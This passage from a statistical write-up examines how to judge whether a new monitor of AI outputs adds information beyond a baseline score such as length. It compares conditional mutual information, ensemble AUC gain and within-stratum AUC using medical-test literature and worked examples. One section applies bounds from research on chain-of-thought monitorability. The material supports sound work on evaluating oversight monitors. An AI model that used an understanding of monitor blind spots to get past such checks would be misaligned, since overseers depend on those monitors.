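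In this example, flagging when either monitor flags gains nothing over the baseline at an equal false positive rate. The combined rule catches 104 positives instead of 100, but it also raises the number of false positives from 100 to 176. The baseline alone could match both numbers, on average, by also flagging a random tenth of the low stratum.

Any either-flags rule has this problem, because it always catches at least as many positives as the baseline does at the same baseline threshold, even if the other monitor flags at random. Macaskill, Walter and colleagues, who studied pairs of yes-or-no medical tests such as Pap and HPV testing, weigh the expected number of extra true positives against the extra false positives when neither option is clearly better. Here the rule adds 19 false positives for each extra true positive, the same ratio as among low-stratum outputs chosen at random.

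A fixed rule can also do worse than the stronger monitor alone, even when the weaker one carries independent information. *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, by Daugman, gives an example with two independent tests of identity. The stronger test wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors and wrongly rejects 0.1% of genuine users, and the weaker test has error rates of 1%. In 100,000 attempts of each kind, the stronger test alone makes 200 errors. Accepting anyone who passes either test makes 1,100 errors, nearly all from impostors whom the weaker test accepted. Requiring both tests also makes 1,100, nearly all from rejecting genuine users.

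Daugman's remedy is to change the weaker test's threshold. For the either-test rule, he requires the weaker test's false acceptance rate to be less than twice the stronger test's error rate. By his own formulas, reducing total errors requires a stricter limit of about 0.1%, the stronger test's error rate. Likewise, a rule that flags when either monitor does normally needs stricter thresholds than the monitors had on their own. Comparing it with the baseline at an equal false positive rate shows whether the stricter thresholds lose more positives than the second monitor adds.

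Daugman's formulas multiply error rates, which is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, stress that the performance of a sequence of tests depends on how the tests are related among cases with the same true status. In the running example, the baseline misses 28.6% of positives and M misses 40%. If the misses were independent, both would miss 11.4% of positives, and the either-flags rule would catch 88.6%. It actually catches 74.3%, because M misses 36 of the 40 positives that the baseline misses. The monitors' separate error rates are therefore not enough to predict an ensemble gain.

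### No gain and no information

For ideal predictors, ensemble gain and conditional mutual information always agree on whether M adds anything. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved this for medical risk models. Let risk(B) be the true probability of a positive given the baseline score and risk(B,M) the true probability given both scores. Then these two statements are equivalent:

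- risk(B,M) = risk(B) with probability 1.
- The AUC of risk(B,M) equals the AUC of risk(B).

The theorem's first statement is the definition of redundancy, which holds exactly when I(Y;M|B) = 0. The theorem covers ten such statements, including equal ROC curves and equal net benefit (a measure that weighs true positives against false positives) at every threshold.

Redundancy obviously implies equal AUCs. The proof in the other direction has four steps:

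1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ROC curve of risk(B,M) is nowhere below that of risk(B), since risk(B) is also a function of the two scores, one that happens to ignore M.
2. If one curve is nowhere below another and the areas under them are equal, the curves coincide.
3. The ROC curve of a true risk, together with the base rate, determines how that risk is distributed across cases. The slope of the curve at each point is a likelihood ratio, and the base rate converts it into a probability. So risk(B,M) and risk(B) have the same distribution, and in particular the same variance.
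4. Because risk(B) is the average of risk(B,M) over the cases with a given baseline score, the difference between the variances is E[(risk(B,M) − risk(B))²]. If this is zero, the two risks are equal with probability 1.

In the running example, M moves the risk up or down by 30 percentage points for a fifth of the outputs, so the difference between the variances is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. This is also how much M lowers the best predictor's squared error.

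The theorem concerns only whether the gain is zero. Two monitors with the same conditional mutual information can have different AUC gains, and a small AUC gain can mean many more positives caught at one threshold. The best stack, with an AUC gain of 0.025, catches 80 positives instead of 20 when only 20 false positives are allowed, but catches no additional positives when 100 are allowed.

Pepe and colleagues advise researchers to estimate the size of the improvement rather than test whether the AUC difference is zero, partly because the standard tests are far too conservative. In their example, diagnosing a narrowed kidney artery requires a risky procedure. Adding a blood test for creatinine to a model based on age, body mass index and a clinical sign raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.82 in 284 patients. At a threshold that sent 80% of true cases for the procedure, the share of patients without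 the condition who would undergo it fell from 44% to 31%. This reduction is much more useful to know than the AUC gain of 0.04, but it is also much less certain. Its 95% interval ran from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 6, while the interval for the AUC gain, 0.01 to 0.08, excluded zero.

### Fitted models and crossing curves

The equivalence can fail when fitted models replace the true risks. A fitted stack that uses both scores may not be the best function of them, so its ROC curve can be above the baseline's at some false positive rates and below it at others. The areas under the two curves can then be equal even though the curves differ.

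*A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* (Zhou, Zhe and colleagues, 2021) compares AUC and average precision as measures of gain. Average precision is calculated by finding, for each positive, the share of positives among the cases scored above it, then averaging those shares. It depends on the base rate and gives most weight to the highest-scoring cases, while AUC weights all parts of the ranking equally.

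Zhou and colleagues computed the exact gains from adding a second marker, with no sampling error, for 3,200 combinations of effect sizes and base rates. The two markers were independent and normally distributed, and the true risk depended on each marker and on an interaction between them. The fitted models left out the interaction, so neither was correct. Although the second marker affected the true risk in every combination, adding it lowered the AUC in 29 cases, always by a very small amount, and lowered average precision in 389, often by much more.

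Two examples with a 1% base rate differ only in the interaction. In both, the second marker raised the AUC by about 0.06. Average precision rose by 0.33 in one example but fell by 0.072 in the other, because the two-marker model there ranked low-risk cases better and high-risk cases worse. In another example, both gains were close to zero although the second marker was informative. When there was no interaction, the two-marker model was correct and all the gains were positive.

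Gains in AUC and average precision differed most when positives were rare. Their correlation across scenarios was 0.89 at a base rate of 50% and −0.09 at 1%. Base rates are usually low in monitoring, and reviewers can read only the highest-scoring outputs, so a gain in average precision, or in positives caught at a low false positive rate, is a better measure of a monitor's practical value than a gain in AUC.

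Zhou and colleagues also give an example with real data, on the loss of ovarian function after childhood cancer. A model using the estimated radiation dose to the ovaries had an AUC of 0.94, against 0.96 for a model using the prescribed dose to the surrounding region, but its average precision was 0.68 against 0.46. It put 37 of 875 patients in the highest-risk group, and 30 of them had the condition. The other model put 13 patients in that group, and 6 of them had the condition. The example compares alternative models rather than measuring an ensemble gain, and it includes only 50 positives, but it shows how much AUC and average precision can differ outside constructed examples.

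Pepe and colleagues accept using performance measures with misspecified models, as long as the models are fitted on one set of cases and compared on another. But they consider poorly calibrated models unacceptable for predicting a patient's risk and want them recalibrated first. A model is poorly calibrated when its probabilities don't match the observed rates. For a monitor that only decides which outputs to review first, calibration matters less than ranking. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores also does not fix crossing ROC curves, which depend only on that order.

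Poor fit usually hides a gain, but some measures can show a gain that does not exist. *The net reclassification index (NRI)* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2015) proves that an index based on how often a new model moves risks in the right direction can be positive for an uninformative marker when the risk function is wrong. It also finds that poor fit cannot produce large gains in measures based on the ROC curve. A badly fitted stack cannot have a higher AUC than the true risk except by sampling error, but a badly fitted comparator can still make the gain look larger than it is, as with the apparent gain of 0.048 over raw length.

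### An upper bound on the gain in accuracy

The size of the conditional mutual information also limits how much an ideal ensemble can gain in accuracy, the share of cases for which the more probable label is the true one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* derives the limit for monitors that read a language model's written reasoning in addition to the prompt. The proof also works with a baseline score in place of the prompt and a new monitor's score in place of the reasoning:

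0 ≤ accuracy gain ≤ √(2 I(Y;M|B)),

with the information in nats, which are bits multiplied by 0.693.

The proof compares the two labels' probabilities before and after learning M. The probability of the more likely label cannot rise by more than the sum of the absolute changes in both probabilities. That sum is at most √(2D) by Pinsker's inequality, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The average of D over all cases is I(Y;M|B). Because the square root is concave, averaging D before taking the root can only raise the bound.

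In the running example, the baseline's best predictions are correct for 860 outputs and the stack's for 920, a gain of 6 percentage points. The bound on this gain is √(2 × 0.0385), or about 28 points. It can be halved to √(I/2), or about 14 points, because one label's probability rises by exactly as much as the other's falls, so each change is half the sum of the absolute changes. Most of the remaining slack comes from averaging over strata. Applying the tighter bound to each stratum gives 31 points in the high stratum and zero in the low one, for an average of 6.2 points, close to the true gain.

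The accuracy gain can be zero even when the bound is positive, because M can change the probabilities without changing which label is more likely. The bound is also of little use when positives are rare. For a monitor that adds 0.0012 bits at a base rate of 0.1%, the bound is 4 percentage points. But calling every output negative is already 99.9% accurate, so no monitor could add more than 0.1 points.

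Both accuracies in the bound are those of ideal predictors. For a practical predictor, the same paper shows that accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where ε is the average divergence of its probabilities from the ideal ones. This limit can be loose too. The logistic stack without an interaction term has an ε of 0.012 nats, so its accuracy could be up to 16 points below the ideal stack's, but both have an accuracy of 92%.

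A practical ensemble can also gain more than √(2I) over a practical baseline. In the chest X-ray data, a logistic regression with the length fifth's number as its input is only 68.1% accurate because it cannot fit a hallucination rate that falls and then rises. Adding the redundant monitor that outputs the log-odds of the true rate in each fifth raises accuracy to 77.9%, a gain of nearly 10 points even though the bound is zero. When a measured gain exceeds the bound by more than sampling error can explain, either the fitted baseline is worse than the ideal one or the estimate of the information is too low.

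## Within-stratum AUC and its exact relation to the other two measures

Within-stratum AUC compares M's scores only between outputs with the same baseline score, so a monitor can't raise it by copying the baseline. In the example of 1,000 outputs, M's AUC is 0.80 in the high stratum, where M flags 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, and 0.50 in the low stratum, where M flags 10% of each.

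The noisy copy C, whose standalone AUC equals M's, has 0.50 in both strata.

### Averaging over strata

Summarizing the strata in one number requires weights, and the choice matters whenever the AUC differs between strata.

| Weighting | Weight of high stratum | Weight of low stratum | Mean within-stratum AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| By positive–negative pairs | 10,000 | 30,400 | 0.574 |
| By positives | 100 | 40 | 0.714 |
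| By outputs | 200 | 800 | 0.560 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.650 |

The pair-weighted mean is the share of all same-stratum pairs that M ranks correctly. The low stratum dominates it because each of its 40 positives forms a pair with each of its 760 negatives.

Weighting by positives comes from *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006). A covariate is a background variable such as a patient's age, and here it is the baseline score. The covariate-adjusted curve plots the share of all positives that M catches against the false positive rate, with a separate threshold in each stratum so that the rate is the same in all of them. The area under this curve is the positive-weighted mean of the within-stratum AUCs.

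Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, compute this area by finding, for each positive, the share of negatives in the same stratum that score lower, with a correction for ties, and then averaging these shares. In the high stratum, a flagged positive scores above 80% of the negatives and ties with the other 20%, so its share is 0.80 + 0.20/2 = 0.90. An unflagged positive ties with 80%, so its share is 0.40. In the low stratum, the shares are 0.95 and 0.45. The 140 shares add up to 100, so their average is 100/140 = 0.714.

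The covariate-adjusted curve does not describe an ensemble. At a false positive rate of 20% in each stratum, M catches 88 positives with 172 false positives, while the baseline alone catches about 104 with the same number of false positives. Setting equal false positive rates makes no use of the baseline's information that an output in the high stratum is ten times as likely to be positive as one in the low stratum.

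Equal false positive rates can still be a goal in themselves. Janes and Pepe give the example of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer that rises with age. A single threshold gives older men far more false positives than younger men, which is a reason to set thresholds by age. Similarly, a developer might not want a monitor to flag harmless long answers more often than harmless short ones.

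White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, faced the same choice of weights for models that predict when patients will have a heart attack or stroke. They compare pairs of patients who have the same value of a covariate. Pair weighting gives each value a weight proportional to the square of its frequency, because both patients must have that value, so they also define a version weighted by the frequency itself. The two versions agree if the model discriminates equally well at every value of the covariate. When it does not, as with M, the AUC of each stratum is more informative than any average.

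### Pairs within and across strata

M's standalone AUC is computed over 120,400 positive–negative pairs, of which 40,400 are within a stratum and 80,000 are across strata. In 95% of the cross-stratum pairs, the positive is in the high stratum, so the baseline ranks the pair correctly.

| Score | Within-stratum pairs ranked correctly | Cross-stratum pairs ranked correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
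| B | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.799 |
| M | 0.574 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
| C (noisy copy of B) | 0.500 | 0.867 | 0.744 |
| Best stack of B and M | 0.574 | 0.950 | 0.824 |

C's standalone AUC is above 0.5 only because of cross-stratum pairs, where the baseline does better than C. The best stack matches M on the pairs within strata and matches B on the pairs across them. Its gain over the baseline is therefore

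10,000 × (0.80 − 0.50) / 120,400 = 0.025.

In general, if the stack only breaks ties in the baseline,

gain = (share of pairs within a stratum) × (pair-weighted within-stratum AUC − 0.5).

Here that is 0.336 × 0.074 = 0.025. The other averages give the wrong gain in this formula. For instance, the positive-weighted mean of 0.714 would give 0.072, almost three times the correct value.

The stack uses M only to break ties in B here, because even an unflagged output in the high stratum (20% positive) is more suspicious than any output in the low one (5%). When M's evidence is strong enough to move outputs past those in another stratum, the formula gives a lower bound, because the best stack does at least as well as ranking by B and breaking ties by M.

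Suppose M flagged nothing in the high stratum, but flagged 20 of the 40 positives and 5 of the 760 negatives in the low stratum. Breaking ties in the low stratum would gain 7,500 pairs. But the 25 flagged outputs are 80% positive, so the best stack also moves them above the whole high stratum, where half the outputs are positive. This puts 20 positives above 100 negatives, gaining 2,000 pairs, and 5 negatives above 100 positives, losing 500. The total gain in AUC is 9,000/120,400 = 0.075, of which breaking ties accounts for 0.062.

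The split also explains why a standalone AUC can change from one test set to another. White and Rapsomaniki analyzed 349,137 people from 82 studies of cardiovascular disease, using the C-index, a measure related to the AUC for data on when events occur. The same risk model tended to have a much higher C-index in studies with a wider spread of ages. After they adjusted for age, the association disappeared. A monitor whose score tracks length would probably also do better on a test set with more varied lengths, if length predicts the label.

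Pooling strata can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Janes and colleagues simulate a medical marker that separates patients equally well at two centres but has higher values overall at one of them. If that centre also has a larger share of positives, the pooled ROC curve is above the curve for each centre. If the shares are equal, the pooled curve is below it, because the difference between centres only adds noise.

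### Two normally distributed scores

Two outputs rarely tie on a baseline that takes many values, such as a classifier's probability, so any gain has to come from reordering outputs with different baseline scores. In a standard model with normally distributed scores, within-stratum AUC still determines the size of that gain.

In the model, B and M each have a variance of 1 among positives and among negatives, and their correlation within each class is ρ. Positives average d_B higher than negatives on the baseline and d_M higher on the new monitor. The standalone AUCs are Φ(d_B/√2) and Φ(d_M/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent scores. The other AUCs follow in four steps:

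1. Fix the baseline score at b. Among negatives, M then averages ρb. Among positives, it averages d_M + ρ(b − d_B). The gap is d_M − ρd_B, whatever the value of b.
2. Fixing B also reduces the standard deviation of M to √(1 − ρ²) in both classes. The separation within a stratum, in standard deviations, is therefore d = (d_M − ρd_B)/√(1 − ρ²), and the within-stratum AUC is Φ(d/√2). It is the same in every stratum, so all the weightings agree.
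3. Let R = (M − ρB)/√(1 − ρ²), which is M with the part predictable from B removed. Within each class, R has a variance of 1 and is independent of B, and its class means are d apart.
4. The log of the likelihood ratio is then d_B·B + d·R − (d_B² + d²)/2, so the best stack ranks cases by d_B·B + d·R. This sum has class means d_B² + d² apart and a variance of d_B² + d² within each class. Its separation is √(d_B² + d²), and the stack's AUC is Φ(√(d_B² + d²)/√2).

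The square of the stack's separation is the sum of the squares of the two separations. M affects it only through d². In this model, the baseline's AUC and the within-stratum AUC therefore determine the ensemble gain exactly. With the base rate, they also determine the conditional mutual information.

Janes and Pepe describe two cases of this model in which the baseline has a separation of 1.5 and an AUC of 0.856. In one, the new marker is weak (d_M = 0.5, for an AUC of 0.638) and nearly uncorrelated with the baseline (ρ = 0.1). In the other, it is as strong as the baseline but highly correlated with it (ρ = 0.9). The formula gives d = 0.352 in the first case and 0.344 in the second. Although the markers' standalone AUCs differ by 0.22, both have a within-stratum AUC of 0.60 and add 0.006 to the baseline's AUC.

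### The same monitor with stronger baselines

The ensemble gain depends heavily on the baseline even when M's within-stratum AUC doesn't change. In the table, d is fixed at 1, which gives a within-stratum AUC of 0.760, and d_B varies. The conditional mutual information is calculated assuming that half the outputs are positive.

| d_B | AUC of B | AUC of stack | Gain in AUC | I(Y;M\|B), bits | Positives caught at a 1% false positive rate, B alone | Same, stack |
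|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.785 | 0.147 | 0.152 | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.022 | 0.074 | 37.2% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 75.0% | 79.8% |

From the first row to the last, the AUC gain falls by a factor of about 34, while the conditional mutual information falls by a factor of less than 5. As a share of the uncertainty that remains given the baseline, the conditional mutual information falls only from 16% to 14%.

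The AUC gain shrinks so much because a strong baseline already ranks nearly all pairs correctly. With d_B = 3, only 1.7% of pairs are in the wrong order, and the stack corrects a net quarter of them. A reader who saw only the gain of 0.004 might drop a monitor that would catch another 5% of all positives at a false positive rate of 1%. But a within-stratum AUC of 0.76 could lead a developer to expect the same monitor to add far more to such a baseline than it can.

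Data on newborn hearing tests show how a modest monitor can help when the baseline is weak. Janes and colleagues analyzed a test called DPOAE on 5,056 ears. Its AUC, adjusted for age and gender, was only 0.629 (95% interval 0.579 to 0.680). But they judged from the plotted ROC curves that adding the test to a model based on age and gender alone substantially improved the curve. Among ears without impairment, age and gender explained less than 1% of the variance in the test's results, so those results could hardly have duplicated the information in age and gender.

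### Correlation with the baseline

In the normal model, for a given baseline, the gain is determined by how well a monitor does alone and how closely it correlates with the baseline. These two quantities often affect the gain in unexpected ways, so it is easy to misjudge redundancy from them. The table uses a baseline with d_B = 2, whose AUC is 0.921.

| d_M | ρ | AUC of M alone | Within-stratum AUC | Gain in AUC |
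|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.097 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.793 | 0.027 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The first four monitors perform equally well alone. The third is redundant because its separation of 1 is exactly what half the baseline score plus noise unrelated to the label would give. The general condition for redundancy is d_M = ρd_B. A monitor can therefore add nothing at a moderate correlation with the baseline, yet add something at a much higher one.

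Negative correlation helps most in this table. In *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013) prove that, for normally distributed predictors, negative correlation is beneficial when each predictor is higher on average among positives, and zero correlation is often detrimental. A monitor that is uncorrelated with the baseline is therefore not always the best choice.

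In the last row of the table, M alone is at chance, with the same distribution among positives as among negatives, yet it adds as much as a monitor that is as good as the baseline. Its within-stratum AUC is 0.207, well below 0.5, so among outputs with the same baseline score, a higher M makes a positive less likely. The best stack ranks outputs by B − M/2. Subtracting M/2 leaves the gap between the class means at 2 but reduces the variance within each class from 1 to 0.75, because M shares some of the baseline's noise. The separation therefore rises from 2 to 2/√0.75 = 2.31.

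Word count can be such a monitor if the baseline is a detector whose score rises with length for reasons unrelated to the label. Stacking with Breiman's non-negative weights would lose the entire gain. Adding the two scores with equal weights would do even worse, lowering the AUC from 0.921 to 0.793.

In this model, the within-stratum AUC matters only through its distance from 0.5. An AUC of 0.207 is as useful as one of 0.793 to a stack that can use negative weights, so a developer who discarded every monitor with a within-stratum AUC below 0.5 would lose some valuable ones.

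Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, apply the same model to CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. Two years before symptoms lead to diagnosis, its AUC is about 0.7, and it detects about 18.3% of cancers at a 5% false positive rate. They find that when a second marker has a fixed positive correlation with CA-125, the performance of the combination is a U-shaped function of the second marker's AUC. By their formula, with a correlation of 0.5, a second marker with an AUC of 0.5 or 0.7 raises the detection rate to 21.5%, while one with an AUC of 0.60 leaves it at 18.3%.

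In Bansal and Pepe's calculations, even an uncorrelated second marker raises detection only to 20.6% if its AUC is 0.6, and to 27.6% if it is as good as CA-125.

All of these correlations are among cases with the same label. A correlation over all outputs also reflects that both scores tend to be higher for positives. In the redundant example, with half the outputs positive, it is 0.63 instead of 0.5. A published correlation between a monitor and length is usually not enough to calculate d, even if both scores are normal.

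### Test sets matched on the baseline

One way to control for a baseline such as length is to build a test set in which every positive has a matching negative with the same baseline score, so that the baseline's AUC is 0.5. The new monitor's ordinary AUC on this set equals its within-stratum AUC if the monitor is a yes-or-no flag, but not necessarily otherwise. In the running example, matching would keep all 100 negatives in the high stratum and 40 of the 760 in the low one, and M's AUC would be 0.714, the positive-weighted mean of its AUCs in the two strata.

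This is generally not true for graded scores. Janes and Pepe warn that matching is not a substitute for adjustment, and that the ordinary ROC curve from a matched study is biased downwards. In the normal model, M's class means on a matched set are d_M − ρd_B apart, but its variance within each class is still 1, because the baseline score still varies from pair to pair. The AUC is therefore Φ((d_M − ρd_B)/√2), without the division by √(1 − ρ²) that appears in the within-stratum AUC. For the monitor with d_M = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the matched-set AUC is 0.760 and the within-stratum AUC is 0.793. Comparing each positive only with negatives that have the same baseline score removes the bias.

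Matching distorts the ensemble gain much more. For the same monitor, the best stack on the matched set has an AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.5 for the baseline, an apparent gain of 0.293. The gain is only 0.027 in the population the set was drawn from.

Developers who know how they sampled the matched set can correct for the sampling. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* (Huang, 2016) weights each case by the inverse of its probability of selection. In the running example, each of the 40 sampled negatives from the low stratum represents 19 negatives. If M flags 4 of the 40, the weighted number of flagged negatives is 20 + 4 × 19 = 96, as in the full data, and M's AUC is again 0.744.

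*Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment* (2026) refines this method for samples matched on baseline risk. The baseline's AUC is known for the full set, so comparing it with the estimate from the weighted sample gives the estimate's error. The paper uses that error to correct the estimated AUC of the model that includes the new marker. This suits monitors that are expensive to run, because the developer needs the new monitor's scores only for the sample.

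### When all three measures are zero

For ideal predictors, Pepe and colleagues' theorem linking redundancy to equal AUCs also covers performance within strata. M is redundant exactly when its ROC curve is the diagonal in every stratum, meaning that any threshold on M flags equal shares of the stratum's positives and negatives.

The proof is short. A diagonal curve means that M has the same distribution among the positives and the negatives in a stratum, so P(M|Y = 1, B) = P(M|B). By Bayes' rule,

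P(Y = 1|B, M) = P(Y = 1|B) × P(M|Y = 1, B) / P(M|B) = P(Y = 1|B),

which is the definition of redundancy. Reversing the steps proves the converse. Strata that contain only positives or only negatives have no ROC curve, but the baseline already determines the label there, so M has nothing to add.

Conditional mutual information is therefore zero exactly when the ideal ensemble gain is zero, and M's within-stratum AUC is then 0.5 in every stratum. An AUC of 0.5 in every stratum does not by itself imply that the other two measures are zero, because a ROC curve can cross the diagonal and still have an area of 0.5. This cannot happen in the normal model, where the within-stratum curve is the diagonal if d = 0 and otherwise stays on one side of it. It also cannot happen for a yes-or-no monitor, whose curve has only one point between its two ends. In both cases, M adds nothing exactly when its AUC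 is 0.5 in every stratum.

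## Constructed cases in which the measures disagree

Conditional mutual information, ensemble gain and the ROC curves within strata all agree on whether a monitor is redundant when the predictors are ideal and the baseline scores within each stratum are identical. Evaluators usually have to simplify by averaging AUCs over strata, fitting a stack with only a few weights, and grouping baseline scores that are close but not equal. Four examples, small enough to calculate exactly, show how much the measures can disagree under these simplifications.

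### A monitor that changes direction

Suppose a response is positive (Y = 1) if it ignores the user's instruction about citations. B is 1 if the user asked for citations and 0 if the user asked for none. M is 1 if the response contains citations. Half the users ask for citations, and half the responses in each group ignore the instruction, so Y and B are independent and each is 1 with probability 1/2. M is 1 exactly when Y and B differ (M = Y xor B). The last two columns of the table give the probability of a positive under two logistic stacks.

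| B | M | Y | Share of outputs | Stack without interaction | Stack with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% | near 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% | near 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 50% | near 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% | near 0% |

M has an AUC of 1 where users wanted no citations and 0 where they wanted them. The two strata have the same size and the same share of positives, so every weighting gives a mean AUC of 0.5. B and M also each have an AUC of 0.5 on their own. But together they determine the label, so I(Y;M|B) is 1 bit, the most any monitor could add.

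*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls xor the canonical example of synergistic information. M carries no information on its own, so the whole bit is synergistic in any decomposition with non-negative parts.

The shifts in log-odds that a citation calls for in the two strata are equal and opposite, so the best weight on M in a logistic stack without an interaction term is zero, and the stack's log loss stays at 1 bit. Other weights would not raise its AUC either. Apart from the constant, the positives score w₁ and w₂ and the negatives score 0 and w₁ + w₂. For any weights, the pairs ranked correctly and incorrectly balance out. With an interaction, the stack can use

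log-odds of a positive = k(−1 + 2B + 2M − 4BM),

which equals k when B and M differ and −k when they match. Its AUC is 1 for any positive k, and its log loss approaches zero as k grows.

A cruder rule, which flags an output when either B or M is 1, beats the stack without an interaction term. It catches every positive at a false positive rate of 50%, so it is right 75% of the time. The theorem that ties a zero AUC gain to redundancy does not rule out this case. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the theorem requires one of the two fitted models to be the true one, and here neither the baseline model nor the additive stack is.

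Standard tests for an association within strata can miss the reversal too. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test sums, across strata, the difference between the observed count in one cell and the count expected under independence. With 200 outputs in the proportions above, the cell with no citation and a negative label holds 50 outputs in one stratum and none in the other, while the expected count under independence is 25 in both. The differences of +25 and −25 cancel, so the test statistic is zero. *Multiscale Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Scanning for Conditional Dependency* (Kang, Mao and Ma, 2026) proves that an extension of the test detects dependence in large enough samples, but the proof assumes that the association keeps the same direction at every value of the conditioning variable.

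The covariate-adjusted ROC curve of Janes and Pepe shows that something is wrong in this example, although the area under it does not. On this curve, M catches half the positives at every false positive rate below 100%, whereas a useless monitor's curve would be the diagonal.

When strata differ in size, the average AUC can be close to 1 even if M ranks every positive below every negative in one stratum. Suppose that 900 outputs are in the stratum where M's AUC is 1 and 100 are in the one where it is 0, with half of each positive. The strata contain 202,500 and 2,500 positive–negative pairs, so the pair-weighted mean AUC is 0.988.

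The misleading measures all depend on a higher M meaning the same thing in every stratum. When it doesn't, conditional mutual information is the measure to trust for deciding whether M is worth keeping, and the separate stratum AUCs show how to use M. The zero gain is still accurate for a developer who will deploy only an additive stack. *Joint modeling, covariate adjustment, and interaction* makes a related distinction between adjusting a marker's performance for other predictors and modelling the risk from all of them jointly, and describes when the two are the same.

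### Positives at both ends of the scale

A monitor can also have an AUC of 0.5 in every stratum and still determine the label. Suppose M ranges from 0 to 1. In each stratum, negatives score between 0.25 and 0.75, half the positives score below 0.25, and the other half score above 0.75. A random positive is then equally likely to score above every negative or below every negative, so the AUC is 0.5. But M determines Y, so I(Y;M|B) equals H(Y|B), its maximum.

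Folding the scale of M at 0.5 gives the distance |M − 0.5|, which has an AUC of 1. A logistic stack with a squared term in M also has an AUC of 1. Adding an interaction between B and M does not help, because low and high scores are equally suspicious and the best linear effect of M is therefore zero in every stratum. Rescaling M does not help either, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

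The ROC curve shows the problem. A threshold of 0.75 catches half the positives with no false positives, and lowering it to 0.25 adds every negative and no positives, so the curve is flat at a true positive rate of 50%. The adjusted curve in the citation example is also flat at 50%, but there one stratum is perfect and the other is reversed, while here every stratum has the flat curve. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) interprets dented curves in radiology similarly, as implying that an observer rates some diseased images very high and others lower than images with no disease.

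Real markers sometimes behave this way. *ROC curve generalization for non-monotone relationships* (Martínez-Camblor, Corral and colleagues) extended the ROC curve to rules that flag scores at both extremes. *movieROC* (Pérez-Fernández, Martínez-Camblor and Corral-Blanco, 2025) applies such rules to gene data from 62 patients with liver cancer, comparing tumours with adjacent healthy tissue. One gene has an ordinary AUC of 0.547 and an AUC of 0.765 under a two-sided rule. At a false positive rate of about 10%, the two-sided rule detects 40% of tumours, compared with 31% for the ordinary rule.

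These figures probably overstate the gain, because the genes were picked to illustrate the method and the AUCs come from the same samples used to fit the rules. For a second gene, a cubic logistic regression has an AUC of 0.759 and a more flexible spline has 0.807. With no restriction on the rule, the AUC is 1.000, because the rule assigns 1 to every value seen in a tumour and 0 to every value seen in healthy tissue. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues include this result as a warning, since it doesn't show how well the rule would classify new samples.

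This case breaks the assumption that suspicion rises steadily with M. To decide whether the monitor contains anything useful, a developer should use the conditional mutual information, or the AUC of a flexible stack on held-out cases. If the deployed system can only flag high scores, the developer should instead use the share of positives caught at the system's false positive rate. Here the monitor catches 50% of positives with no false positives, which would be an excellent result for a monitor that looks worthless by AUC.

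### Copies of the baseline in coarse strata

Coarse strata produce the opposite error, making a redundant monitor appear to add something. Let the baseline score B be uniform between 0 and 1, and let an output with score b be positive with probability b. The new monitor is an exact copy of B, so its information given B is zero and no ensemble can gain from it.

Almost no two outputs share a baseline score, so an evaluator might divide the range of scores into five equal bins. M's AUCs within the bins are 0.685, 0.579, 0.567, 0.579 and 0.685, with a pair-weighted mean of 0.598. They are above 0.5 because B still varies within each bin. In the lowest bin, the chance of a positive rises from 0 to 20%, and M tracks that rise.

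Kang and colleagues state that mixing groups in which two yes-or-no variables are independent can make the variables dependent. Mixing can also hide a real dependence. *Lost in the Bins* (Liu, 2026) describes the same problem for economists who compare, say, private and public school students within an income bracket. The private school students may have higher incomes even within the bracket, so the economists would attribute part of the effect of income to the school.

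For this construction, the AUC in a bin of width w centred at c is

0.5 + w / (12c(1 − c)),

and the pair-weighted mean over K equal bins is 0.5 + K/(2K² + 1). The table shows what an evaluator would find with different numbers of bins. The gain in the fourth column is the AUC of the exact score minus the AUC of the bin number.

| Bins | AUC of M in the lowest bin | Pair-weighted mean AUC | Apparent gain in AUC | I(Y;M\|bin), bits |
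|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.279 |
| 5 | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.675 | 0.550 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.671 | 0.525 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three measures are wrong with five bins, but the within-stratum AUC is the most misleading because its mean of 0.598 looks like a modest real contribution, while a gain of 0.013 might not attract much attention.

Doubling the number of bins roughly halves the excess in the mean AUC. It has little effect on the AUC in the lowest bin, which never falls below 0.667 however narrow the bin is, because the risk still starts from zero. Looking only at the bin with the highest AUC would therefore be misleading with any number of bins. The lowest bin has little effect on the pair-weighted mean because it contains few positive–negative pairs.

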